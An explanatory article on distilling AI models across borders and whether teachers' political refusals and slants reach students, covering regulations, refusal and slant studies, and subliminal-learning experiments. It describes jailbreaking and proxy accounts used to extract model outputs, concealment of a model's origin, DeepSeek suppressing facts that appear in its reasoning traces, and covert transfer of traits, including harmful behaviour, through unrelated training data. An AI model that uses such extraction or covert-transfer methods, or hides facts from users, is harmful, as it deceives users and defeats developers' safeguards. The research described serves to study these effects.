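# Cross-border distillation and the political values of national AI models

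## What distillation is and what it can do to a model's values

Distillation is a way of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and some also distil competitors' models. This can become a diplomatic matter when the teacher and student come from different countries. US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July 2026, and the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne.

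Most of that dispute is about capability, but a model also has value constraints, which are limits on what it will say or do. Some serve safety, such as a refusal to help with a weapon. Others are political. A model may refuse to discuss a banned subject, or its answers may have a systematic slant. A student can end up with its teacher's constraints, with none of them, or with those of a different government. The outcome depends a good deal on what the student is trained on.

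### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The scores are determined by the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They started from the observation that a model's wrong answers contain information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, yet that chance is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. A student that copies only the top answer never sees this, so they trained it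 on the whole list of probabilities. To make the small ones count, they divided each score by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option *i*. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities and a higher one flattens them. Write $p_i$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ for the student's, both at the same temperature. The student's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is then

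$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

and it is lowest when the two lists agree. Where correct labels were available, Hinton and colleagues added an ordinary loss term for them with a considerably lower weight, and multiplied the term above by $T^2$, because its effect on the weights otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation by adding up the same loss at every word position in a sentence.

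Mechanically, a political slant is a large number of small preferences for some words over others. In an invented example, the text so far is "The government's response to the protest was", and the only possible next words are "harsh", "firm" and "lawful". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the untrained student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the loss is −(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.99. Its minimum is about 0.80, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training moves each word's score in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities for that word, so "harsh" goes up and the other two go down. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would be 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which gives the less likely words more weight.

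Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after they corrected a single number that controlled how likely it was to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. A student model can therefore learn about a subject left out of its training examples, at least when it is trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

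### Learning from text alone

Across company borders the student usually does not see them. A developer that sells access to its model does so through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and sends back text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, describe this as the practical situation for anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude, the models of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic: no scores, no weights, only the answers. The mathematics then becomes simpler. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the teacher's list of probabilities collapses to a 1 for the word that the teacher happened to write and a 0 for every other word, and the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer *y*, the student minimises

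$$L = -\log q(y \mid x)$$

averaged over all the pairs collected.

Suppose the teacher in the example wrote "harsh". The table compares how hard each method pushes the student's score for each word.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from full probabilities | Push from the text "harsh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harsh | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| firm | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
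| lawful | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

In the last column, the two downward pushes depend only on the probabilities the student already assigned. They no longer reflect that the teacher gave "firm" twice the probability of "lawful". Sampling many answers would recover this information. In a thousand answers to the same prompt, the teacher would write "harsh" about 700 times, and the average target would again be close to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Whole sentences have far too many possibilities for that, so Kim and Rush trained on one high-scoring translation per sentence. In their German experiments, such a translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. A slant in values that appears in most of a teacher's answers will therefore be plainly present in the text, while one that appears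 once in a thousand answers may never reach the student.

To distill a model, the developer of the student writes or gathers prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards unwanted answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Reuters reports that in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 bilingual examples to train the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a paper from the same university that month, reported that a base model (the weights from which further training starts) could beat o1-preview on a mathematics competition after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of such examples.

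The discarding step matters for the student's values. Refusals tend to use stock wording, so a simple text search can find and delete most of them. The choice of prompts matters just as much, since a student trained only on algebra gets no direct examples of its teacher's answers about elections.

Plain fine-tuning also has a weakness, according to Chen and colleagues, because it shows the student good answers but never teaches it what to avoid. They instead record the student's own answers before training, pair each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and train the student to prefer the teacher's. With GPT-5 as teacher and four students from the Qwen and Llama families, this matched or beat the leading methods in 15 of 16 comparisons of general chat quality. The method is not specific to quality, though. If the teacher answers political questions that the student used to refuse,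 the same training would presumably teach the student to answer them, or to refuse them if the roles were reversed.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, thinks the word "distillation" is misleading here. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls today's practice a use of synthetic data and points out that the 2015 method is impossible through an API that does not return the necessary probabilities. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, developers use copied answers mostly to start an early stage of post-training, the training after the main run that shapes how a model answers, refuses and reasons. More filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning follow, in which the student produces its own attempts and receives rewards for good ones. At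 each of these later stages, the student's developer can keep, weaken or overwrite what came from the teacher.

### Three practices that public debate runs together

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is one of three ways to benefit from someone else's model. The second is to download an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone copy, run and alter, and train it further. The third is to steal weights that the owner keeps secret, by breaking into a computer system or bribing an employee. A distiller collects text and still needs a model to train, while someone who downloads or steals weights starts with a complete working model.

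Distillation and the reuse of open weights can occur together. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes six smaller models made by fine-tuning open weights on 800,000 examples. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen and two from Llama, made by the American company Meta. Each of the six could have got a political habit from DeepSeek's data or from the weights it started with.

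Official and press language often blurs the line between distilling a model and stealing its weights. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum on foreign distillation. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models. The passage of the memorandum quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* describes a different method, which uses tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts written to get around a model's limits). Neither requires a copy of the weights. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House bill with "Model Theft" in its title is also aimed at extraction attacks and the networks of fraudulent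 accounts behind them. Government Executive (2026) reports a presidential memorandum that treats distillation as one concern within a programme to stop models from being "stolen, copied or compromised". Judging by Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, however, the joint advisory of three US security agencies uses the plain technical meaning of distillation.

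Lambert objects to the blurring for a different reason. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the phrase "distillation attack" will give a bad name to a technique that most of the industry uses, when the actual offence is jailbreaking or abuse of an API. The essay also describes a developer who uses GPT to make training data for a small model that converts PDF files to text, uses that small model to produce a large body of clean text, and trains a third model from scratch on that text. It is hard to say whether the third model is distilled from GPT, but very little of GPT's values could carry over to it, because people wrote the text and the small model only transcribed it.

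### Where a constraint sits, and whether outputs carry it

Developers can place a value constraint at four points. They can leave banned material out of the pretraining data, the enormous body of text from which a model first learns language and facts. They can train refusals and slants into the model in post-training. They can write system instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and which tell it how to behave. Or they can run an external filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them.

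| Place of the constraint | Do the teacher's answers carry it? | Do the weights contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | In part, where it shapes what the teacher writes | Yes |
| Post-training | Yes, if the prompts bring it out and the answers survive filtering | Yes |
| System instructions | Only their effect on the answers | No |
| External filters | Hardly at all | No |

Post-training constraints transfer most easily, because a refusal or a slanted paragraph is text that a student can be trained to imitate. Gaps in the teacher's pretraining data transfer poorly. The student has its own base model, which may have been trained on the documents missing from the teacher's data, and training on a few thousand of the teacher's answers about chemistry will not erase that knowledge. The student does not receive the teacher's system instructions, but if they made the teacher cautious,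 the student learns that caution as a permanent habit that does not depend on the instructions. When an external filter blocks an answer, the distiller receives an error or a stock message and discards it, so the student is not trained on it.

The last column shows why the difference between outputs and weights matters politically. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights gets all of its trained constraints along with its abilities, and has to work to remove them. A distiller starts from a different model, with whatever constraints it already has, and that model picks up the teacher's constraints only if training on the teacher's outputs transfers them.

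### Four operations on a model's values

Four things that a developer can do with a foreign model recur in the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

1. Taking the capability and leaving the constraints: a developer collects a foreign model's answers on mathematics and code, where refusals are rare, and trains on nothing else.
2. Adding new constraints: Anthropic, in its 2026 accusations against Chinese laboratories, said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders.
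3. Removing constraints from a foreign model: the American company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 further, so that it would answer questions on subjects censored in China, and released the result as R1 1776.
4. Hiding where a model came from: the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without naming the Chinese open-weight model underneath.

The evidence for these cases differs in kind. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that developers found an internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl", in Composer 2's API responses, and that a co-founder then admitted the model was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Passing outputs or weights through further training until their origin or original constraints no longer show is often called laundering, and here one leftover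 label revealed the origin. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic observed the requests themselves but inferred that the answers went into training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) marks this inference with the word "likely".

The claim that a student model learns its teacher's abilities but not its safeguards is made more often than the evidence warrants. Anthropic asserts that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, goes further and says that students with strong coding skills have learned "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training. Neither document reports a test of the claim. It is nearly true by definition for external filters, but whether a student learns trained refusals depends on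 which prompts the distiller sent and which answers it kept.

Kratsios's memorandum, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, adds another confusion by saying that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Perplexity could strip the constraint from R1 because R1's weights already contained it. A student that learned only from its teacher's algebra and code may never have had the teacher's safeguards, so its developer would have had none to strip.

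## What governments require models to say, and how models differ in practice

A developer that distils a foreign model usually wants to offer the resulting model to the public at home, where the government may have rules about what a model can say. China applies such rules to AI services open to the mainland public. The United States also has a written rule, but it covers only models that federal agencies buy.

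### China's rules for public services

In July 2023, seven Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI to adhere to the "core socialist values", an official list of national and civic virtues. It forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes further bans on "harming the nation's image" and undermining national unity. It also describes Article 17, under which a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the CAC before launch. In 2024, 238 services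 did so.

The regulation does not specify how a company shows that its model complies. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee numbered TC260-003, supplied quantitative tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, followed it and took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and Shanghai Jiao Tong University among its drafters.

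Both documents name the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven are harms to individuals such as defamation, and two concern wrong or useless answers in fields like medicine. The developer writes three banks of test questions, updates them regularly, and tests the model on a random sample from each.

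| Bank of questions | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The tests reward slanted answers as well as refusals. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse at most 15 in a sample of 300, so one that refused everything about Chinese politics would fail. Its answers must not harm the national image, and TC260 also tells providers to guide the model towards "positive" content.

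Both documents apply the 90% test to the model's own output, before any other processing. A company therefore has to build most of the constraint into the model, usually in post-training, and cannot pass by putting an external filter in front of an unconstrained model.

Still, a pass is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Companies write their own questions, and under TC260-003 they may also run the assessment themselves. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% threshold as a requirement but moves the refusal rates and question bank sizes to an appendix marked "for reference". The CAC does enforce the rules, however. According to Pan and Xu, it ran a campaign against the abuse of AI between April and July 2025, and afterwards reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

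### Chinese models trained on foreign answers

The Chinese rules apply to a service regardless of what its model was trained on. A model trained on Claude's answers must meet the same tests as one trained on Chinese newspapers if its developer offers it to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt developers that do not offer their models to that public. Pan and Xu's statement that the government must approve all models from China before release is therefore too broad.

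TC260-003 required any company building a service on a third party's foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to choose one registered with the regulator. This ruled out a public chatbot running on an unregistered GPT or Claude, and presumably also one built by fine-tuning an unregistered Llama. It did not rule out distillation, because the student has its own weights and the finished service does not include the teacher. GB/T 45654-2025 has no such requirement. It only recommends that a service disclose which foundation model it uses, though regulators may still ask for a registered one when a company files.

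The rules on training data apply more directly to distillation, although neither document mentions it. They define training data as everything that goes directly into training, so a teacher model's answers count. Companies must filter out "illegal and unhealthy" information and reject any source with more than 5% such content. They must also "reasonably" combine foreign and domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. A distiller who collected an American model's answers about Chinese dissidents would have to remove many of them before training, but could keep its answers about algebra.

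Another rule forbids companies from collecting data "that others have expressly declared may not be collected". This might cover a model's answers if the provider's terms prohibit training on them. But the standard's examples are websites that block automated collection and people who refuse to share personal information, so a contractual ban may not qualify. TC260-003 also barred companies from training on information that China blocks. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, but the clause may have covered only blocked web pages, and the 2025 standard drops it. A regulator who wanted to stop a laboratory from distilling foreign models could probably find grounds in these texts, but their main effect is to make laboratories that distil remove politically unacceptable content from the data.

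### The American rule for federal purchases

President Trump signed the American order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies that can distort AI models. That December, the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

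The guidance requires agencies to ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. It has nothing like China's question banks, sets no pass rate, and lists no forbidden subjects. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract but can still sell the same model to everyone else. The guidance does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) said the guidance reads more like the government's handling of high-risk contracts than like the order's language about wokeness.

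The guidance lets an agency ask whether any training took place outside the United States and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Honest answers would reveal Chinese political training in a Chinese vendor's product, but they could miss distillation. An American company that trained its model in the United States on a Chinese model's answers could truthfully answer no to both questions. The contract requirements do not cover models that agencies download under a free open-source licence, although OMB tells agencies to check these models against the two principles before use.

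### How often models refuse

To tell whether a student model has picked up its teacher's politics, one has to know how the two differed before distillation. Refusals are the easiest difference to count. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained typical refusal wording.

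BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu compared several explanations for this difference. The Chinese models refused less often in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training text is not the main cause. The difference between the two groups also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. Weak technology or commercial caution would probably have made the Chinese models refuse harmless questions too.

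This makes government rules a likely cause but does not prove it. The ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least often of the Chinese models. But it also came from a university, which may explain the difference just as well. Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish causation. The study also includes only one recent Chinese model, DeepSeek, which dates from 2025, while the other three date from 2023.

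Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely, a form of restriction that a count of refusals doesn't capture. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan, which refused most often, was within the American range at about 8%. Some of these answers disputed the question, some left out the essential point, and some were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

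It is hard to tell from a wrong answer alone whether a model is hiding a fact or does not know it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compares DeepSeek's final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts with its reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that the model writes before answering. The paper found that DeepSeek suppressed information in the answers it gave, as well as refusing some prompts outright. If a fact appears in the trace but not in the answer, the model evidently had access to it. The method works only where the trace is visible, and it misses any fact that the model leaves out of both.

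### How the answers differ in slant

When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek in Chinese whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the model answered that Taiwan has always been an inseparable part of China. Measuring this kind of slant takes more judgement than counting refusals, because someone has to decide which answers count as slanted.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, checks models for statements that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test consisted of 190 open-ended questions about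 Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The result implies that the American models also repeated some of these narratives. The ratio doesn't show how common the narratives were, since 4% against 1% is the same ratio as 40% against 10%.

In its next test, reported in December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese. Because the test counts the talking points a model agrees with, it is closer to a measure of slant than of censorship, the term CAISI uses. A model that refused every question would presumably score near zero. These scores cannot be compared with the ones from September because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions.

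CAISI's tests are designed to find a Chinese slant, and they cannot show whether American models favour American government positions. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as telling the centre to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Not every later evaluation includes such a test. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost.

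*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from ordinary Chinese-language news articles instead of a list of sensitive subjects. Both models were asked every question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, for a total of 7,200 answers. The study found more Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment in DeepSeek-R1's answers. Because it tested only one model from each country, it cannot show whether the difference comes from the country or the company. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites a 2025 study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism as well as politics.

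In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from China, the United States, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. They used prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in each of the six UN languages that the model supports. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They converted these ratings to scores between 0 and 1. They also labelled each person with political tags from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union or for centralisation, and averaged the scores for each tag to profile every model in every language. This method did not require them to define a neutral or correct answer.

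The largest dimension, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation between profiles, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. A smaller one, accounting for 11.3%, ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the language and the country, it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

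Models from one country also differed among themselves. Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive values more highly than xAI's Grok did, while Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model leaned towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's Qwen leaned comparatively towards the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues think Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. A developer choosing which of these two models to distil will therefore find different politics in their answers, even though the same government regulates both companies.

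Buyl and colleagues filtered out descriptions that did not fit the person's Wikipedia summary. This would usually remove refusals and invented biographies, so the results concern only slant. Each model judged its own text, and might have rated its own slanted text as neutral. The researchers did not try to identify what caused the differences between models, because most developers publish too little about how they train them.

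### The effect of language and of filters

The same model can give politically different answers in different languages, as Kimi's scores of 26% and 7% illustrate. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a test by SpeechMap.ai that put 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. The models' answers were closer to the state's position in Chinese. The language of the prompts therefore affects which values a distiller collects. Someone who gathered Kimi's answers in English would collect far fewer party talking points than someone who gathered them in Chinese.

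*Model Audit*, a 2026 project, isolates this effect by comparing each model only with itself. It asks nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 828 questions about the leaders, institutions and reputations of six countries, once in Chinese and once in English. A panel of AI judges then decides which of the two answers is more favourable. This removes the need for a neutral reference point, but a model that is equally slanted in both languages would look balanced. The judges are also language models and may be slanted themselves.

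A model can score low in a language and still show some slant. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models. According to StopFake, it found that none was completely free of Chinese "information guidance", with traces in languages as different as Hindi, Russian and Indonesian. Its standard was much stricter than CAISI's, because a single trace means a model isn't completely free of guidance but barely changes an average score.

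Results also depend on where in the system researchers test. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights, so its results exclude any filters in DeepSeek's own app. Pan and Xu used APIs, and their figures exclude cases they saw in manual checks where services shut down whole conversations. *Controlling information in the age of AI* examined three Chinese chatbots as consumers use them, from accounts set to New York and Simplified Chinese. It found that all three closely followed Beijing's official narratives, and it observed censorship in real time. People who use these apps are therefore likely to meet more restrictions than CAISI measured, though CAISI's results are the better guide for those who run the downloaded weights.

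## How much of a teacher's values passes to its student

A student readily learns the opinions and refusals in its training text, sometimes from only a few dozen examples. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that it can also pick up a teacher's leaning from answers about arithmetic or science that express no opinion. This hidden transfer is usually weaker when the teacher and student have different base models, as they normally do when a Chinese laboratory distils an American model.

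### Opinions and refusals in the training text

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) measured how many censored answers it takes to make a student censor. The researchers added a few of R1's answers giving the Chinese government's position on Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples that others had assembled for distillation, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 10 added answers, the student censored 82% of its answers to 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the researchers replaced the text of 10 answers with one fixed refusal, the rate reached 98.5%, perhaps because identical wording is easier to learn.

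Adding the 30 examples moved the student's scores on three mathematics and science tests by less than four points, so a developer who tested only for ability would not notice the censorship. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects other than Taiwan. Qwen is a Chinese model and may already have learned the official position in its earlier training, so a model without that background might need more examples.

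Suppose a Chinese laboratory collects 100,000 answers from an American model. Of these, 98,000 concern mathematics, code and science, and 2,000 touch on politics. The laboratory can keep the political answers, delete them or rewrite them.

If the developer keeps the 2,000 answers on political subjects, which make up 2% of the data, the student will probably learn to discuss those subjects much as the American model does. Naseh and colleagues got strong effects when censored answers made up 1% and 3% of the data. However, their examples all took the same position on one subject, while 2,000 answers spread evenly over 100 subjects would give the student only 20 on each.

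If the laboratory deletes the teacher's political answers, the student's will come mainly from its own base model and later post-training. But deletion is rarely complete. A filter that removes 99% of the political answers leaves 20 behind, and these are more likely to be opinions within answers on other subjects, such as economic history, than refusals in stock wording. It is unclear whether 20 would affect the student. Ten were enough in the Taiwan experiment, but they made up 1% of the data, while 20 would make up only 0.02% here. The experiment does not show whether the effect depends on the number of examples or their share of the data.

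If the laboratory rewrites these answers to follow the official position, the student learns that position along with the American model's mathematics. The "censorship-safe alternatives" that Anthropic says DeepSeek requested would do this. If the rewriting reaches only 1,500 of the 2,000 answers, the student could follow the official position more than three quarters of the time, judging by an experiment that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training covered, the more common view made up an even larger share of the model's answers than of the training data. The effect was weaker when the model reasoned before answering.

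### Transfer through unrelated data

Even perfect deletion might not remove everything. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the central experiment with open-weight models:

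1. They told a teacher in its system instructions that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

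The student often named the teacher's animal. In the test with wolves instead of cats, an unaltered Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while a student trained on the numbers did so in up to 50.4%. When Nief and colleagues removed Qwen's default system instructions before asking the question, the same student's figure fell to about 13%. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that earlier experiments had passed on harmful behaviour as well as tastes, through computer code and worked mathematics as well as numbers.

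Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. It applies to a teacher and a student that start from the same weights, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let *d* be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a prompt *x*, let *J(x)* be the table of numbers describing how much each of the model's scores changes when each weight changes. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about *J(x)d*. One small training step that reduces the squared difference, averaged over the prompts, changes the student's weights by

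$$s = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, d\right]$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over prompts. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together weight by weight and add up the results:

$$d \cdot s = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J(x)\, d\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If *d* came from a training step that strengthened the trait, *s* either strengthens it too or leaves it unchanged.

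For example, a model might have only two weights, and raising the first by 1 might make it love cats, so *d* = (1, 0). On a prompt about numbers, the model's single score rises by 0.2 for each unit of the first weight and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. The teacher, whose first weight is 1 higher, scores 0.2 higher than the student. With $\eta$ = 1, the student's step is (0.2 × 0.2, 0.5 × 0.2), or (0.04, 0.10). This step, from training on numbers alone, moves the student 4% of the way towards loving cats.

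The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. The student's first weight may have nothing to do with cats, and its scores differ from the teacher's in many ways besides the trait, so the sum can be negative. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) also points out that the theorem covers only a single step of training, whereas real distillation takes thousands of steps and usually works from text instead of scores. The original experiments were still consistent with the theorem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that students did not pick up a love of owls when the teacher started from a different model than they did.

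On this evidence, a student built on Qwen should pick up little of Claude's or GPT's politics from training on their algebra answers. Transfer is a greater concern when the teacher and student derive from the same base model. If a company fine-tunes its own copy of Qwen on answers from another company's Qwen derivative, the two models meet the theorem's condition almost exactly, and the student could acquire a political habit that no reader would find in the data.

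### Exceptions between different base models

Later work has weakened the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers document the training. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and counted a success only when the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

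| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

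Traits passed between different models far more often than by chance, so the teacher and student do not need to share a base model, but the typical gain was small. The largest gains in the Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language, which a commercial developer would not accept. Most of the models had only 160 million weights, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours.

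When students learned instead from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and models with a shared base had no consistent advantage. This matters for the direction of transfer between countries, because an American company can compute all of these probabilities after downloading an open-weight Chinese model, but a Chinese laboratory can't get them all through Claude's API.

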